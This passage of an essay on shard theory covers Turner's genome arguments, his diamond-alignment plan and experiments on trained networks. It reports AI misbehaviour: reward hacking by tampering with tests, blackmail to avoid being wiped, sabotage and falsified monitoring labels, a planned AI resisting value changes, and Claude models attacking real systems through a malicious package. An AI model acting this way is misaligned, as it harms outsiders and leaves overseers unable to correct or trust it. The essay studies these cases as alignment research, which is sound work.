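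Explaining the second property, keeping one's goals through an ontological shift, requires a step beyond the juice example. LDAIXI looks for diamonds with a fixed test written in advance, whereas the juice-shard grew together with the concept it uses. When the child learns that juice is made of molecules, she can still recognize a pouch, and her routines about juice still refer to something. She may also have many such routines, triggered by the colour, the taste or the word, and a discovery that disrupts one may leave the others intact. This would explain the easy cases, in which the old concept survives, but it explains little about what happens when the concept itself breaks up.

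Pope and Turner acknowledge gaps in the theory. They do not know how the brain computes embarrassment after a drunken text message, since the genome almost certainly has no detector for such messages. They also found an experiment on pigeons that seems to contradict their account of the sunk cost fallacy. Udell adds that people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, and sometimes learn from them long after the event. The theory does not explain this if credit assignment is innate and crude. He thought the theory would probably fail, but that its rivals also had little support.

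One LessWrong reviewer wrote that most of shard theory's true claims already appeared in work on predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain mainly predicts its inputs, and that its new claims were mostly confused. Another reader worried that learning from reward would also reinforce successful deception, as it sometimes does when developers train AI on human approval. Turner replied that if shard theory is true, such processes are the only ones known to have produced human-compatible values, so anyone arguing that they must fail for AI has to explain why they did not fail for people. People may be bad at deceiving each other, as the reader had suggested, while a more capable AI might be better at it.

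### Information inaccessibility

The simplest rival explanation is that the genome hard-codes what we care about. Turner's argument against this begins with a problem like the one AIXI's programmers faced with diamonds. A network may learn a concept of trees, but nobody knows before training which of its circuits will hold that concept, so a designer cannot write a program in advance that counts the trees the network believes exist.

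According to Turner, the genome has the same problem with the brain. It can attach a circuit to the nerve cells of the retina, whose location is predictable, so that the circuit responds to anything that looks like a cute face. But each person learns the concept of death separately and stores it in a slightly different way, so the genome can't attach a circuit to that concept. If so, no innate circuit fires exactly when someone thinks about death, their family or cheating on a partner. The genome also can't contain a routine that detects when a child's basic picture of animals has changed and repairs the child's values to match.

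Turner argues that learned concepts don't form in a consistent enough place in the brain for the genome to specify their location. People blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the place where sighted people store the concept of a person would miss it in them. Yet blind people care about others too.

Turner sees three possibilities: the problem can be solved and the genome solved it, the genome solved it in a way that AI designers cannot copy, or the genome cannot access most learned concepts. He argues for the last. It would mean that people get their alignment properties from a fairly simple set-up of rewards and learning rules, which would make it more plausible that a trained network could get them too.

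### The heritability critique

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cited a meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. Political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too. If genes only set up a few crude rewards before birth, Miller would expect their influence to fade as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

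Miller also thought that the inaccessibility argument would wrongly rule out the evolution of body parts such as the spine. Spines evolved without the genome scanning a finished one, because genes that happened to build better spines spread. He saw no reason why a fear of death could not evolve in the same way.

The replies turned largely on what heritability measures:

$$h^2=\frac{\text{variance in a trait due to genetic differences}}{\text{total variance in the trait}}$$

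Genes build feet, but having two feet has a heritability near zero because most people who lack a foot lost it in an accident. Playing basketball is probably heritable because height is, but the genome does not contain the rules of basketball. So the heritability of a value does not show whether the genome hard-codes it. Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in values, and he said that shard theory concerns how they do it.

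Shard theory largely adopts Steven Byrnes's account of the brain. Byrnes suggested that the rise with age happens because, if people differ in their innate rewards, each will gradually find the ideas and ways of living that suit them. For example, a child whose rewards incline her towards authoritarian politics cannot become an authoritarian until she has heard the arguments for it.

Turner agreed that evolution can favour genes that tend to produce people who care about their group, but he doubted that it can build a detector for one particular learned thought. The comparison with the spine doesn't address this doubt, because a spine doesn't require the genome to find something that the body has learned.

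I think these replies successfully defend inaccessibility against the twin studies, but Miller's evidence still matters for AI. If genetic differences shift people's values this much, a designer who wanted human-like values might have to get many of the innate settings right. Byrnes guessed that describing the reward system would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. He would not call the system crude, and thousands of lines is still a lot to work out when nobody has written them yet.

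### Turner's change of mind

Turner has recorded his estimates of the chance that he is wrong about the genome. He first put the chance that evolution had found a circuit that detects thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about an 8% chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events of this kind. In August 2022 he lowered that estimate to 3%, partly because of a 1950s debate about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had considered pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to evidence that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg.

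In October 2024 he raised the figure to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that sends chosen learning updates to chosen parts of a network, so that what the network learns from them ends up in a roughly known place. Turner said it now seemed possible that the genome does this, but he did not claim that it does. His odds rose from about 1:32 to 3:7, a factor of about fourteen.

This doesn't undermine the first three premises of the argument from existing minds, since people still value real things and there is still a reason why. The fourth becomes less certain. If the genome steers some concepts to known places and attaches circuits to them, people may care about each other, or keep their values when their picture of the world changes, partly because of wiring that an ordinary training run lacks. Turner said in reply to Miller that if the cortex did not start out largely random,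 he would wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found and would put less weight on shard theory's account. A 30% chance that the genome can reach learned concepts is a reason for similar doubt.

Engineers can do gradient routing, so if the genome relies on a similar method, designers might be able to copy it to help align AI. It might also help with the choosing that Kumar found missing in the human case, because a designer who knows roughly where a concept will form can attach a reward there. But designers would have to build this in deliberately, and nobody knows which concepts the genome routes, if any.

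## How trained networks fare on the four properties

Turner's post does not apply his list to trained neural networks. Most of the relevant experiments also had other aims, such as finding the circuits behind a network's behaviour or stopping a commercial model from blackmailing people. But Turner did publish a prediction about how a trained network could acquire something like the human properties.

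### Turner's plan for a diamond-making AI

In October 2022, two months after the post, Turner described in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* how ordinary training might produce an AI that values diamonds. He presented it as a story with invented details, many of which he expected to be wrong. The story ends with the AI taking over the world and perhaps killing everyone. Turner accepted this ending because he was asking only whether designers could instil a chosen value, and diamonds are simpler than human values. He wanted an AI that makes a great many diamonds, whatever else it cares about. In December he added a note that he was not trying to get a pure diamond maximizer, which he thought would be extremely hard.

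The training goes roughly like this:

1. A large network learns to predict many kinds of data, with more diamonds in them than usual, and so acquires a concept of diamond.
2. It learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. The designers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that are not diamonds.
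4. They set it harder and harder tasks, including chess and real mazes, and reward it with a diamond nearby at the end of each.
5. They offer it gambles, such as two diamonds for certain with a penalty, or an even chance of five diamonds with a reward.

The third step has to come early, before the network can plan far ahead or recognize that it is in training, so that it cannot pretend to care about diamonds. To treat diamonds and sapphires differently, it needs something that distinguishes them, and it already has a concept of diamond that it can use. The gambles train it to prefer an average of 2.5 diamonds to a guaranteed 2, so that it does not settle for a few.

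If the plan worked, the network would have the first three of Turner's properties. Its decisions would depend on its concept of a diamond, which is a latent object. Its picture of the world would keep changing, but each reward would strengthen the routines that use the diamond concept, so the concept would stay in use. The network would also come to model itself, because what it sees next depends on what it does next. Once it understood its own training, it would avoid updates that made it care less about diamonds, since it would predict that they lead to fewer diamonds. It might restore an earlier saved copy of itself if it noticed its values drifting.

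Turner listed an ontological shift among the open questions. Suppose the AI believes it is a robot with a body and then learns that it runs on servers in many places. It is unclear whether a value like "being near diamonds" would still work for such an agent. Turner thought this would become clearer with more thought and a better understanding of how values form.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied the same month. He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce a robot that steers towards diamonds but never learns to think. Harder tasks would teach it to think, but they would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected the AI to pick up goals similar to the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things or for being close to diamonds.

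Soares thought the mixture would not last once the AI began to reflect on it. Someone may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but that doesn't mean the enjoyment will outlast the unease when they reflect. Soares saw no argument that an AI with many shards would settle on diamonds. He also thought the plan missed the point of the original problem, which was to learn how to aim a mind reliably at one simple thing.

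Turner replied that chess and mazes do require thought, and that he had never claimed to solve the maximization problem. He agreed that other shards would form and that failing to get a proper diamond-shard was one of the main ways the plan could go wrong, but he considered this a research question rather than a fatal flaw. About reflection, he answered that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject any new values it expected to produce no diamonds.

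That answer works only if the diamond-shard is already dominant when the AI starts to reflect, and Soares meant much of what he wrote to cast doubt on this. One commenter thought the shards most closely tied to planning, such as a drive for power, would have the advantage then. Other shards might be like a person's urge to eat ice cream, which has little influence on their considered view of what matters.

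Another reader questioned whether early training has such lasting effects. Each update changes a larger network less, so the order of training may matter less. But larger networks also usually train on more data, which might restore the effect. Nobody has carried out Turner's plan, but experiments have tested some of the ideas behind it.

### Cheese, tasks and scores

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inner workings of a small network, with 3.5 million parameters, that moves a mouse through mazes. Turner supervised the project. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always put in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Seeking cheese and heading for that corner would therefore have earned much the same reward.

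When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two at a fork. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for walking distance, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers a shard-like pursuit of it.

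About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of 128 channels track the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. In 200 mazes, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one number, out of 32,768, to a high value often made the mouse go to the matching spot as if there were cheese there. Moving the actual cheese still worked better than these edits, so the network probably has other circuits that track it.

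The experiment shows that an internal signal for an object can steer a trained network. It is weaker evidence that the network values a latent object, because the network sees the whole maze from above and the game has no difference between cheese and a picture of cheese. For the same reason, no experiment in this game could show whether the mouse would refuse a perfect fake. The mouse's interest in the corner also doesn't show how often training goes wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar maze, credits Evan Hubinger with proposing such tasks in 2019 as a way to make networks learn the wrong goal.

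Language models give a better test because they can often get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to write a program might tamper with the tests so that any program passes. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack during training also became clearly more misaligned on separate evaluations, while models that never learned to hack did not. Most of this difference disappeared when the training prompt presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

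A model that hacks does not necessarily value its score the way AIXI values its reward. As with the baby and the juice, the computations that led to the hack need not include any thought of the score. The effect of the prompt also suggests that the hack alone does not determine what a model learns to value. A better test would offer the model a new way to raise its score that had nothing in common with the tricks it had learned. A model that valued the score for its own sake should take it, while a model with only a habit of tampering with tests might not.

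### New situations and new concepts

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a network's values survive an ontological shift. An experimenter would have to give a network a value that depends on some concept, teach it a theory in which that concept breaks up, and then observe what the network pursues. Researchers have done more work on whether values carry over to new situations.

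Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this in Claude, the family of language models made by the AI company Anthropic. In one of their tests, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and also that Kyle is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept its fate. In the other two tests it has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then gave it further training on various sets of examples:

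| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The most important result is in the last row, where the training examples show Claude only giving advice to a user who has to decide what to do. This training worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests, and it did better on a broader assessment of Claude's behaviour. Training on close copies of a test can make its results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

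Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and act, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for Turner's plan because it needs an early value to survive a lot of later training. But the later training here rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Turner's AI would have to keep valuing diamonds while training rewarded it for winning at chess.

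These results show that a disposition learned in one setting can govern behaviour in another, but not which things the model values for their own sake. Claude might refuse to blackmail Kyle because it cares about him, because it values following the rules, or because it has learned to reason in a way that usually ends in refusal. The tests also put Claude in new situations without changing its concepts, since Kyle and blackmail mean the same to it before and after the training.

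Another experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* comes a little closer to changing a model's concepts. Researchers trained a model on synthetic documents meant to convince it that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under adversarial prompts, and judged its own hacks more favorably. But the documents did not have the same effect as the earlier prompts, and learning to hack still made the model more misaligned in general. The model may have changed how it classified hacking while keeping its dispositions. Or it may have only learned to talk differently, with its concepts hardly changed, as the paper's title suggests. A test of the second property would have to rule out that explanation.

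### Models that misjudge their own situation

Language models can reason about themselves as things that the world can affect. In the blackmail test, models that choose blackmail typically argue that shutdown would prevent them from achieving their goal. AIXI cannot reason about itself in this way, but here the ability leads to worse behaviour, so it does not always benefit the principal.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that involved finding a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant they did. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's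 database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic first believed the model's account but later thought this was a mistake. Investigators restarted the run from various points and changed the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might be doing harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When investigators showed single pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model was able to interpret the evidence, but having a task to finish changed how it did so.

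Two other models failed in different ways. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and concluded that the whole internet was a replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped at once. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When investigators added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.

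AIXI's blind spot is built into its formula, whereas Mythos 5 could consider that its surroundings were real but kept finding reasons to think they weren't. Its failure is closer to that of a person who knows that cocaine is addictive and takes it anyway. The incidents show that a model can have a workable picture of its own situation and fail to act on it.

They are weaker evidence of the model's terminal values. Mythos 5 may care only about finishing the task, or it may also care about outsiders, but too little to abandon a nearly finished task. The effect of the hints on Opus 4.7 suggests that authorization matters to that model, at least as a condition on its actions.

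Models' written descriptions of themselves are of limited help. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. The problem may get worse, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. He gives this as one reason his team at Anthropic now puts more work into monitoring what happens inside a model.

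### Small changes in training

Nobody seems to have measured pairwise misalignment between trained networks. Several experiments show how much a small change in training alters behaviour, which is a related but easier question.

The maze network was one of fifteen that Langosco and colleagues trained in the same way except for the size of the region where the cheese could appear, which ranged from a single corner square to a 15 by 15 block. Mini and colleagues found mostly the same patterns of behaviour in more than a dozen of these networks. Turner had expected something similar for his diamond plan. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* he guessed that a few mistaken rewards would weaken the AI's interest in diamonds only slightly, apart from a few sudden drops when the interest was already weak.

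Language models can be more sensitive to changes in their training data that a designer could easily consider minor. Kutasov and colleagues finished preparing their examples of advice by having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test runs instead of 1%.

Different versions of a model can also behave very differently. In a simulated version of the security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Even a single model's behavior varies a lot between runs. The internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that the internet was real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic reran parts of the incident. Comparing two training runs would therefore require many samples from each model, because with only a few,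 chance variation might be mistaken for a difference in values.

Models from different companies often misbehave in similar ways, but this does not imply that their pairwise misalignment is low. Anthropic has described cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud or falsified labels used to monitor AI. Some of the dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues wrote for training give an AI the chance to sabotage a rival AI's work to protect its own goals. Two models that both did this would look almost identical in a test, but if either one won, the outcome would be bad by the other's values.
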